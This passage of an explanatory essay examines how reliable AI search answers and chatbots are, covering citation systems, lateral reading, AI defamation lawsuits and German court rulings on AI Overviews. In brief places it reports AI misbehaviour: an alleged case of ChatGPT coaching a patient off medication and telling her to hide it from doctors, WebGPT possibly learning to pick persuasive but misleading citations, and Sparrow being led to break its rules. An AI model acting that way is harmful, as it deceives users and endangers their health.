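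Lange worries that a specialist who always accepts a system's verdict may lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. He argues for this without measuring it, and he thinks his rule reduces the danger because users have to stay alert for the four exceptions. Lackey describes a more sudden loss, in which a person who has relied entirely on one authority stops trusting it and may find that they never gathered any other evidence. That could happen to a chatbot's users if a new version turned out to be worse.

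Hardwig would answer that people cannot be independent everywhere, so they have to choose where to be. A parent who will feed a child for years has good reason to learn how to read a nutrition label, but loses very little by trusting a chatbot on how to descale a kettle.

How good a system has to be also depends on what people would do without it. A parent with a question at midnight is more likely to guess, ask a relative or read the first search result than to consult a paediatrician. A system that is right 91% of the time may be much better than any of these likely alternatives, but it may also be worse. If the first search result is the health service's own page, a parent who would have read it gains nothing from a summary that might misreport it. People with no better source within reach gain the most.

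The harm a mistake could do matters as well. Waiting until a baby's first birthday to serve honey does almost no harm, even if the advice to wait is wrong, but serving it earlier on bad advice could make the baby seriously ill. A parent can therefore act on a "no" at once, but should check a "yes" with the nurse.

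## The case for safeguards: users who check and providers who are liable

A parent who acts on a chatbot's "no" but checks a "yes" with the nurse is relying on the chatbot, with a safeguard against its mistakes. Many people think such reliance is acceptable as long as something catches the errors. Some would leave this to users, who should be able to see the evidence behind an answer and check it. Others would make the companies responsible, by holding them legally liable for false statements.

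### Systems that show their evidence

The first version guided the design of early systems that cited web pages. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and save passages as references, then write an answer from them. The researchers first trained it to imitate people doing the same task. They then asked people to compare pairs of answers, trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, and used those predictions to pick the best of 64 drafts. The references made the comparisons easier because judges could look at the quoted evidence instead of researching an unfamiliar question from scratch.

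Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Judges preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the forum's highest-voted answers 69% of the time. The researchers also warned that because their method rewards references that persuade the judges, a capable model could learn to pick convincing passages that misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

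DeepMind's GopherCite had to back each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a page. In *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) report that judges found its answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set from the same Reddit forum. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest.

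DeepMind also used the method in Sparrow, a conversational model. In *Improving Alignment of Dialogue Agents via Targeted Human Judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) had it search when a reply needed evidence and show the passage it used. Judges found 78% of its replies to factual questions plausible and supported by the evidence. The team also trained it to follow 23 rules, including one against giving medical advice. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

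These percentages measure plausibility and support, not accuracy, and they come from judges whose task was to read the evidence. The safeguard works for the public only if people check the citations and the citations are good enough to check answers against.

### Leaving the page

Readers can open a cited page to see whether it supports the answer, but the page itself may be wrong. Media literacy teachers recommend checking it by lateral reading, which means leaving the page to see what others have written about it.

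The term comes from research by Wineburg and McGrew, published in 2019 as *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*. They watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. In one task, participants compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, with the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had split from it over adoption by same-sex couples. All the fact-checkers judged the academy's site more reliable, as did half of the historians and a fifth of the students. Many historians and students stayed on the sites and judged them by their logos, layout and references. The fact-checkers glanced at each site, then opened new tabs to find out who ran it.

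If a chatbot cites the recipe blog that says babies can have honey from six months, for instance, a search for health authorities' advice on honey will probably expose the mistake. The parent should skip any AI Overview in the results, though, since it may draw on the same blog.

### When a check is worth making

Nobody can check everything, so users need a rule for choosing. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is wrong, $d$ the chance that a check would find the error, $L$ the average loss from acting on a wrong answer, and $c$ the cost of the check. Someone who acts without checking can expect to lose $pL$. Someone who checks pays $c$ and still suffers the loss when the check misses an error, which comes to $c + p(1-d)L$. Checking is therefore worthwhile when:

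$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Both sides can be measured in time. Suppose someone asks a trivial question, such as how long a film is, and a wrong answer would make them wait ten minutes.

Suppose a parent asks whether a child who has bumped their head needs a doctor, and the answer is no. If one in fifty parents who wrongly accept this answer ends up with a harm they would give 1,000 hours to avoid, the average loss is 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) provides a possible value for $p$. In September 2026, the researchers put 3,611 health questions to Google, including one about a bumped head. Doctors had written marking criteria for each question, and some criteria described a specific inaccurate or dangerous claim. Among the AI Overviews with such a criterion, 22.2% contained the bad claim.

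The other figures here are guesses:

| | Film length: search again | Bumped head: open the cited pages | Bumped head: phone a nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error, $p$ | 5% | 22% | 22% |
| Chance the check finds it, $d$ | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Average loss, $L$ | 10 minutes | 1,200 minutes | 1,200 minutes |
| Loss avoided, $p \times d \times L$ | 0.45 minutes | 79 minutes | 238 minutes |
| Cost of the check, $c$ | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |

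The answer about the child's head is worth checking, but the one about the film is not. Phoning the nurse is the better check, even though it takes longer. The 22% figure is too high for an average health question because it covers only questions where doctors had foreseen a particular mistake. But with these numbers, the call is worth making if more than about 1% of answers are wrong.

Checking can also lead users to reject a right answer. A parent who opens a page about the vitamins in honey may reject correct advice to wait before giving it to their child. If $f$ is the chance that a check makes someone reject a right answer, and $M$ is the loss when that happens, the benefit of checking falls by $(1-p) \times f \times M$.

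Under the rule, checking may not be worthwhile even when an answer is risky. If no available check is likely to find an error, $d$ is close to zero and checking is a waste of time, but the user still faces an expected loss of $pL$. When that loss is large, the user shouldn't act on the answer.

The obvious objection is that checking uses up the time the system was supposed to save. Suppose a user needs six minutes to answer a question by reading the pages, half a minute to read an AI answer and four minutes to check it. Ten questions take an hour without the system, 45 minutes with it if the user checks every answer, and 13 minutes if the user checks only two. Most of the saving comes from the answers that the user accepts unchecked.

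The case for user checking depends on people choosing the right answers to check. They usually have some idea of how much a mistake could harm them, but much less idea of how likely one is. Sources may also be missing where users need them most. Agnoli and colleagues found that 17.6% of the overviews for high-risk questions cited no sources, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones.

### Errors that hurt someone else

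The rule counts only the reader's own loss, but some false answers mainly hurt other people. Late in 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that, according to the company's complaint, former customers had read in Google search results that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices and that the company had settled. No government had ever sued it. A customer who believes such a claim can easily hire another contractor and so has little reason to check it, but the company loses the contract.

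Readers who have a reason to check would repeat one another's work. If 100,000 people each spend two minutes checking the same false claim, they spend more than 3,300 hours in total. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should put the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, which here seems to be the provider. In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) argues that American courts should hold the companies responsible for the harm their chatbots cause.

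However, checking is harder for a provider than this suggests. LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, noted in a ruling on Google that the software writes a new text for every search. An employee's approval of one answer therefore doesn't cover the answer the next reader gets. A provider would need automatic checks on each answer, or a way to correct errors once someone reports them.

### Lawsuits in the United States

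Wolf River's March 2025 suit against Google was one of at least six AI defamation suits in the United States over about two years. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of another proceed, brought by James Keene, a self-described former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that Google described him as serving a life sentence and attributed this to a Wikipedia article that contains no such claim. His amended complaint, filed on 14 October, alleges that AI Overviews kept repeating false claims until at least late September, long after he had told Google they were wrong.

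In July 2026 a judge also refused to dismiss the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Starbuck is seeking $15 million over false statements by Google's AI tools. Both judges have decided only that the suits may continue, not that Google defamed anyone.

American law makes such suits hard to win. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. That is difficult when no employee saw the statement before it appeared. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses an unusual theory in Starbuck's case, based on incriminating text that the company's own chatbot allegedly produced. A more conventional argument is that the company ignored a complaint, since it can no longer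 claim ignorance after receiving one.

Defamation law doesn't help someone who takes bad advice, because a wrong answer about honey doesn't damage anyone's reputation. Harmed users have to rely on other law, such as negligence or product liability, and several are now trying. A Florida pastor claims that ChatGPT's medical advice made him delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reported a suit by the parents of Bowen Wan. They allege that a version of ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure drug and told her to hide it from her doctors, and that she later died. Nobody has proved these claims, and the harm may have come from what the model learned in training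 and how it responded, not from pages it retrieved.

### Rulings in Germany

German courts have gone further. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court rejected surgeons' complaint about an AI Overview because it did not find the text false when read in full. But it accepted that Google could be liable for an incorrect overview, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*.

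The Munich ruling reported in June 2026 was issued on 28 May. A publishing group had found that searching for one of its brands together with the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes", followed by accusations that the publisher used subscription traps, changed its name frequently, and sent unexpected bills for services such as directory listings after supposed phone calls. The first source cited was a law firm's warning about a different business, and the warning did not mention the publisher. The regional court (LG München I, 2026) barred Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

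German law had treated search engines leniently, because nobody could use the internet without them and they cannot vet every page they list. The Munich judges held that this reasoning does not cover AI Overviews. Google's software had combined several pages into a statement that none of them contained, so the statement was Google's own. Google could have compared it with the cited pages, and people do not need overviews to search the web. The judges added that the publisher could hardly sue the owners of the cited pages, who had never made the accusation. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability very unusual.

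The order is preliminary. Google says it plans to appeal and that the case concerns narrow, specific errors, according to techhelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, which relays a Reuters report.

Four days after the Munich decision, LG Berlin II ruled for Google. A perfume company had complained that AI Overviews and AI Mode named cheap imitations of its brands. The court held that Google was only providing the technical means for presenting other people's content. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Berlin case was about trademarks, and a company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication. The perfume company had also said explicitly that it was not accusing Google of failing to act on a warning.

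A third court has since sided with Munich. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that AI Mode confused a doctor with another former professor and attributed to him the other man's suspension, criminal conviction and employment disputes. The doctor wrote to Google the day he found out, but Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter did not help either. On 24 September 2026, less than four weeks after the doctor discovered the error, a court in Aachen barred the statements. The judges remarked that Google could have found the error by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI.

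### Disclaimers

Providers label their answers as AI-generated and warn that they may contain mistakes. In Munich, Google defended itself against liability by arguing that users know they must not trust such text blindly and can check it through the links.

LG München I rejected this. It compared an overview to a newspaper headline, for which a publisher is liable even if the article would correct the reader's impression. The overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to look further. The judges also said that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

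A disclaimer counted for more in an earlier American case. In May 2025 a state court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong, and the journalist who received the claim had quickly established that it was false. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact, and it also found no negligence, actual malice or damage. That reasoning is less convincing for someone who types a company's name into Google and reads the first thing on the page than for a professional who already had doubts.

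### Regulators

European regulators looking at AI Overviews are mainly concerned with competition. In December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into how Google uses publishers' content for AI, over lost traffic and compensation. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which allows the regulator to impose rules on AI Overviews. In January 2026, it proposed that publishers should be able to keep their pages out of them. In the United States, a federal judge ruled for Google in antitrust suits over AI Overviews brought by the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske, according to *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026).

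None of this makes an answer more accurate, and if many good publishers withdrew their pages, answers could get worse. The EU's AI Act does not fix this either. The Munich judges noted that it gives people in the publisher's position only the right to complain to a supervisory authority, in addition to any claims they have under national law.

### What liability might cost

Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Munich and Berlin rulings, warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own statement could encourage overly restrictive moderation. A provider that is liable for bad answers but earns little from any single good one has a reason to refuse to answer whenever it is unsure.

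GopherCite's results give an idea of what users gain and lose when a system declines to answer. At the rates its developers reported, answering 300 factual questions would produce 240 good answers and 60 bad ones. Declining the 100 least certain questions would leave 180 good answers and 20 bad ones, so users would avoid 40 bad answers but lose 60 good ones. That trade is excellent when the questions are about medicines but poor when they are about films.

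A refusal also inconveniences users less in a search engine than in a chatbot, because the ordinary links are still on the page. Google already withholds AI Overviews from some searches, and Xu and colleagues found markedly fewer of them on politically sensitive topics. In the Munich case, the judges found that Google had offered nothing to support its suggestion that liability would make AI in search impossible.

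Liability could also narrow the range of sources. A cautious provider might draw only on large publishers and official bodies, and drop the forums and review sites where customers describe bad experiences. Such sites carried real complaints about the Munich publisher, from customers who had paid for subscriptions and not received them. Companies can also threaten to sue over accurate criticism, and the provider's cheapest response is to delete it. Readers who would have benefited from the warning never learn that it was removed. PPC Land reports that German businesses already systematically use the complaint procedures of the EU's Digital Services Act to remove online reviews.

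One compromise is to make providers check an answer only after someone complains. The Munich judges considered this but did not need to decide on it, because the publisher had complained twice. The compromise would spare companies from vetting every sentence, and it seems to work to some extent, since later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

But people can complain only about answers they know of. The doctor in Aachen found out because a colleague happened to search for his name and the word for "suspension". A wrong answer about honey doesn't name anyone, so probably nobody would report it until a baby fell ill.

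## How an error enters a single answer

If nobody is likely to report a wrong answer about honey, it is better to prevent it, and how to do that depends on where the error comes from. The parent may have asked a misleading question, the search may have missed the health service's page, or the model may have misreported what the page says. In each case, the parent still sees a fluent answer with links.

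### Questions that assume something false

An error can be in the question, before the search begins. A parent who asks how much honey to give a ten-month-old with a cough has wrongly assumed that some amount is safe. The system will probably search for doses, and the best-matching pages may give doses for older children. A good answer has to correct that assumption instead of giving a dose.

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested models on about 13,000 true and false claims about health, science and general knowledge. They made five requests about each claim, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article that supports the claim with citations. They also compared models that reason, writing out intermediate steps before answering, with the same models answering directly.

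Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning versions still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, depending on the model. When the request was a demand for an article supporting the claim, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%. The experiment used models from 2025 and tested how they handled the request itself. It did not test whether retrieved pages would have corrected them.

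A system can also wrongly reject true claims. With reasoning switched on, the small open model Qwen 3 8B rejected 67% of false claims instead of 55%, but it accepted only 70% of true ones instead of 77%. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) gives an example from the errors that journalists at 22 public broadcasters found in ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. One broadcaster asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two astronauts had spent more than nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned, but Gemini's answer called this a misconception and suggested that science fiction films might have caused the confusion.

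### When the search finds nothing good

A search engine returns its best matches even if none of them is good. In May 2024, soon after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, people found that the query "How many rocks should I eat?" produced advice to eat rocks for their minerals. Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post about that month's errors, attributes the answer to a data void, meaning that few reliable pages addressed the question. Hardly anyone had asked it before. One page that did address it was a satirical article, apparently from The Onion, according to Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*. A geological software company had also posted the article on its website, and the overview linked to that copy.

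More often, a search finds pages on the right subject that leave out the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the problem with a question about which laboratory's Room 404 gave the "404" error page its name. A page explaining that mistyped addresses cause 404 errors is relevant but insufficient. Sufficient text can still be wrong, like the recipe blog that allows honey from six months.

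Joren's group gave models questions from three standard collections together with retrieved text. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro label the text as sufficient or insufficient, after checking that its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 test cases. In one collection, 55% of the questions came with insufficient text.

Models were less likely to decline a question once they had some retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals fell from 84% of questions to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%, and GPT-4o's from 34% to 31%. Many of the extra answers were right, which is partly the purpose of retrieval. But Rashtchian and Juan report that the smaller model Gemma gave wrong answers to 10% of questions with no text and 66% with insufficient text. Some of that gap may be because the questions with insufficient text were harder.

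The larger models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and others came from what the model had learned in training. In other cases, an incomplete page supplied the one fact the model lacked. So an unsuccessful search makes a wrong answer more likely, but not certain.

Reasoning does not seem to have made models better at declining unanswerable questions. Sathyanathan and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which reasoning models were less likely than others to decline them. Users can't rely on a model's confidence as a warning either. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports experiments in which models' confidence did not reflect how unreliable their evidence was.

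### A joke read as advice

The best-known error in an AI Overview also dates from May 2024. Someone searched Google for "cheese not sticking to pizza". According to Futurism's *In Deep Dish*, the advice in the overview was to mix some of the cheese into the sauce and then add about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue.

The Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* links this advice to an 11-year-old Reddit comment. The commenter liked a brand of school glue but thought any non-toxic glue would work. According to downes.ca, the comment had eight upvotes and was posted in a thread called "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily".

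The model took the glue advice from a comment in a thread about exactly the searcher's problem. Almost any measure of similarity between a query and a page would have ranked that thread highly, and the overview reported the comment quite faithfully. The advice was inaccurate even though the comment supported it.

Someone reading the thread had several hints that the comment was a joke, including its few votes and the remark that the glue adds a unique flavour. A system that cuts pages into passages may lose some of these hints. Even without them, a language model should have been able to reject the advice, since its training text makes it plain that glue is not food. But models give retrieved text a lot of weight. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) cites experiments in which models largely accepted such text even when it contradicted what they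 had learned in training. This helps them answer questions about recent events, but it can also lead them to repeat jokes as fact.

Google responded with more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and on forum posts that could mislead people. Roytburg reports that the glue advice still reappeared for a time, with a news article about the original mistake as its source.

Similar failures continued in 2025. Yezza and colleagues describe Perplexity citing De Speld on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, without mentioning that De Speld is a Dutch satirical site. Copilot cited outdated pages. It stated that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC page from 2006, and that NATO had 30 members, citing a 2023 article from before Sweden joined and brought the total to 32.

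Copying makes bad pages harder to recognise. The article about eating rocks looked more serious on a software company's website than it would have in a satirical newspaper. If five sites copy a false figure from one another, they look like five independent sources. Some people also publish false pages deliberately.

### Pages that disagree

A search often returns pages that contradict one another, and Wan and colleagues studied which pages a model's answers agree with. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to collect pages on both sides. They then gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and told it to answer using only these. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. For one of the five models, LLaMA-2, the data covered 238 questions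 and 2,208 paragraphs.

The researchers also edited paragraphs to see what would change the win rate. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective made little difference or lowered it. Adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question raised it substantially. The models chose between two paragraphs rather than ranking pages from the whole web, but the result fits the pizza case, where the thread's title nearly matched the query.

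The models had no site names or dates and had to answer yes or no, so they couldn't find out who published each page or explain the disagreement, as a careful person would. Sometimes the explanation is simple. Of two pages about coral snakes, one mentioned species in Africa and the other listed only places in the southern United States, apparently because it was about a different group of snakes. A plain "no" to a user who asked whether coral snakes live in Africa would hide this.

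These models date from 2023, but later systems also leave things out. In 2025, Copilot cited an article about a radio debate between two opposing views but mentioned only one of them, according to Yezza and colleagues. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested six research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. They scored how much relevant retrieved text each agent neglected, from 0 for none to 1 for systematically ignoring the most relevant parts. The six scored between 0.10 and 0.48. The neglected passages did not necessarily contradict the rest, but readers of the report would not know that the agent had left them out.

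### Details the model adds or changes

A model can also misreport a good page. Yezza and colleagues describe an answer in which ChatGPT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the cited source, only 29 of the 219 had enough data for a judgement, so climate change had intensified 86% of the events that researchers could assess. A reader of the answer would have concluded that the figure was 11%. In another answer, ChatGPT gave the number of bird flu cases in the UK as the combined total for the UK and Europe.

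Sometimes the model seems to answer from what it learned in training rather than from the page it cites. In May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although the page it cited correctly reported that he had died and that Leo XIV had succeeded him.

Models may go beyond their sources partly because they have learned from people who do. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined three collections of conversations used to train chatbots, in which people had a short text about the topic to draw on. Two linguists checked samples of these people's replies and found that between 62% and 66.5% contained something the text did not support.

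Dziri's group then trained three models on the conversations, and most of them departed from the text even more often than the people had. On the collection with the 62% figure, GPT-2 did so in 81% of its replies and DoHA in 68.5%. CTRL, whose developers had designed it to stay close to the text, did so in only 36%, but it often copied large chunks that did not fit the conversation. On the other two collections, CTRL did slightly worse than the people.

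These figures are not error rates, because most of the human additions were opinions or personal experiences, and some of the added facts may have been true. But the figures suggest that a model trained to imitate conversation will learn to make such additions. More recent systems still do. Zhan and colleagues found that 10% to 15% of the agents' claims had no support in anything the agents had retrieved. The study used tasks that other agents had handled badly, so the share is probably lower for ordinary questions.

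### Explaining a wrong answer

A model can also add false details to justify a mistake it has already made. It writes one word at a time, so if it begins an answer with "No", it will tend to go on to explain why not.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number was prime, whether any senator from a given state had attended a given university, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before working through the question. ChatGPT got 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 got 17%.

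When the researchers asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 answered that it is not, because it equals 13 × 745. But 13 × 745 is 9,685. In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. Across all the questions, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

Telling the models to think step by step before answering removed all the errors about senators and most of the others. About 95% of the remaining wrong answers followed the same pattern, in which an early mistake was followed by claims that the model could identify as false when they were presented separately.

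Reasoning models now do this kind of working routinely, and such puzzles are no longer much of a challenge, but factual claims still cause trouble. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two reasoning models had supported a false claim. In about 47% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its working but then made a small error while assembling evidence and built on it. In 43%, it left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. In about 12%, it invented evidence.

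### The wrong link

A system that adds its citations afterwards may match a correct warning about honey, written from memory, to the blog post about its vitamins.

Zhan and colleagues distinguished unsupported claims from claims that were supported by a page the agent had retrieved, but not by the page it cited. The second kind made up between 7% and 21% of the total, depending on the agent. A citation may also point to a page that does not exist. ChatGPT, for example, cited a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040", but Yezza and colleagues report that there is no such article and that the EU has no official policy of that name.

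### From one answer to the next

An error in one answer can carry into later ones, because the model uses the earlier conversation when it replies. Suppose the parent of a ten-month-old asks about honey, and a chatbot wrongly says it is fine from six months. When the parent then asks, "How much?", the system rewrites the question as a search for how much honey to give a ten-month-old, which falsely assumes that honey is safe at that age.

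Such mistakes may be hard to correct. According to *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), a false premise or a series of wrong answers strengthens a model's association between the subject and the wrong result. In the experiment by Sathyanathan and colleagues, models also agreed with false claims more often when the request stated them more confidently. A parent who has just read that honey is safe will probably phrase the next question confidently. These findings don't show how often errors persist in real conversations. But together with Zhang's results, they suggest that anyone who doubts an answer should ask the chatbot about the claim again in a new conversation, using a neutral question.

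### Long research tasks

A research agent may run dozens of searches, planning each one based on what it has already found. Zhan and colleagues tested agents from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, Grok and Salesforce on 100 tasks. They chose 75 of these because two other agents had done badly on them, and made the other 25 unanswerable by altering a detail. They split each agent's visible work into single claims and planned actions, then checked these with software that had reached 95% accuracy on a standard fact-checking test.

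Excluding Grok, only 0.2% to 1.8% of the planned actions built on an earlier false or unsupported claim, which is lower than warnings about cascading errors might suggest. In tasks with 50 actions, a rate of 1% would mean one such action for every two tasks. Still, one may be enough to lead an agent to research the wrong company or year. The percentages also exclude statements in the final report that rest on earlier mistakes.

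The agents ignored parts of the request much more often. They overlooked between 4% and 28% of the conditions users had set, depending on the agent. For instance, an agent might search for jobs but ignore that the user wanted full-time ones. Its report would then fail to answer the question, even if every claim in it were true and properly cited.

An early mistake does not have to persist. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) defines a measure of how the amount of invented content changes as AI agents pass text along a chain. The measure is negative if the amount falls from one agent to the next, about zero if it stays the same, and positive if it grows.

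### When errors multiply and when they cancel

Suppose each step behind a single answer has the following chance of going right if all the earlier steps did. The numbers are assumptions.

| Step | Chance that it goes right | Chance that every step so far went right |
|---|---|---|
| The system interprets the question correctly and catches any false premise | 97% | 97% |
| The search returns a good page | 92% | 89% |
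| The model relies on the good page and not a bad one | 93% | 83% |
| The model reports the page correctly | 95% | 79% |
| The system cites the right page | 92% | 73% |

Each of the five steps succeeds more than nine times in ten, but only 73% of answers get through all of them without an error. The share of accurate answers is higher, at 79%, because a wrong link doesn't make an answer false.

Even an estimate of 79% accuracy is too low, because an answer can be right after a step has failed. When the text was insufficient to answer a question, the larger models that Joren and colleagues tested were still right 35% to 62% of the time. If 45% of answers are right despite a failure of any kind, accuracy rises to 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.45, or about 88%.

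A second search can make more answers correct. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product for searching companies' documents. The product checks whether the retrieved text covers every part of the question and searches for anything missing. One test question asked which of the two most-watched television season finales was longer, and by how much. A simpler system might identify *M\*A\*S\*H* and *Cheers* but find no running times. The new system ran another search for the running times and found that they were 150 minutes and about 98. It answered 90.1% of 824 questions correctly even when it had to work out which of four document collections to search, and Google reports that accuracy rose by up to 34% compared with standard retrieval.

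That test used a fixed set of documents, so it didn't include the jokes and outdated pages found on the open web. A check for missing information would not have stopped the glue advice, because the Reddit comment answers the question completely. Comparing the comment with other pages about pizza probably would have stopped it, since few recommend glue.

The benefit of such a comparison depends on the other pages. Suppose a system gets 884 of 1,000 answers right and 116 wrong, and comparing sources flags 70% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, about 125 in all. If the system answers those 125 questions again and gets 75% of them right, the number of errors falls from 116 to 66.

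If many of the other pages copied the same falsehood, the comparison might flag only 20% of the wrong answers. The system would then redo 67 answers, 44 of which were already right. Even if it got 75% of them right, the number of right answers would rise only from 884 to 890. Redoing answers helps only when the new ones are right more often than the flagged ones were. In a data void, there may be no other pages to compare.

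The same reasoning applies to long research tasks. Let $e$ be the chance that a step introduces an error into work that has been sound so far, and let $r$ be the chance that a step corrects an existing error. The chance that the work is sound after $n$ steps is:

$$P_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

If each step has a 2% chance of introducing an error, the results are:

| Chance that a step corrects an existing error | Sound after 20 steps | Sound after 50 steps |
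|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 36% |
| 5% | 78% | 72% |
| 20% | 91% | 91% |

Without correction, the formula reduces to $(1-e)^n$, so the chance of sound work keeps shrinking as the task gets longer. With correction, that chance levels off at $r/(e+r)$. An agent that corrects a fifth of its existing errors at each step is therefore about as reliable after 50 steps as after 20.

Factual errors may be harder to correct than mathematical ones. Sathyanathan and colleagues note that reasoning models can revise a faulty step in mathematics or logic, but that factual questions give weaker signals of an error. For example, anyone can multiply 13 by 745 and see that the result is not 9,677, but the sentence "Honey is safe from six months" contains no sign that it is wrong.

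## How often the answers are wrong

The estimate of 88% accuracy for a single answer rested on assumed figures. Several groups have measured accuracy since 2025 and found error rates from about 4% of answers to more than half. Much of that variation comes from differences in the questions they asked and what they counted as an error.

### Short questions with one right answer

At the request of The New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 short factual questions in October 2025 and again in February 2026. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's version of the Times article, reports that 85% of the overviews were correct in October and 91% in February, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. One overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986.

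The questions came from SimpleQA, which OpenAI built to test language models. Oumi's software took a screenshot of each overview and converted it to text, and GPT-5 compared the text with the reference answer. Oumi says people checked a small sample of these judgements by hand. An overview counted as correct if it got the requested fact right, even if it got other facts wrong. Oumi left out overviews whose citations it could not trace to particular passages, so it probably graded fewer than 4,326 overviews.

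Google objected, correctly, that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, estimates that about 3% of its reference answers are wrong. A correct overview would be marked wrong on those questions, so they could account for up to a third of the 9% that Oumi marked as errors. Google prefers a smaller version whose answers it has checked. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other.

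The second objection is harder to weigh. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one AI model had got wrong. Everyday questions are probably easier, which would make the true error rate lower. But every SimpleQA question has a single, undisputed answer that doesn't change over time, unlike many everyday questions.

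The newspaper also published an estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would make 51 million of those answers wrong. The newspaper seems to have assumed that every search produces an overview. Xu and colleagues got one for only 13.7% of trending searches, which would reduce the estimate to about 7 million an hour. Even this lower figure relies on applying an error rate from difficult questions to all the easy ones.

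### Questions about the news

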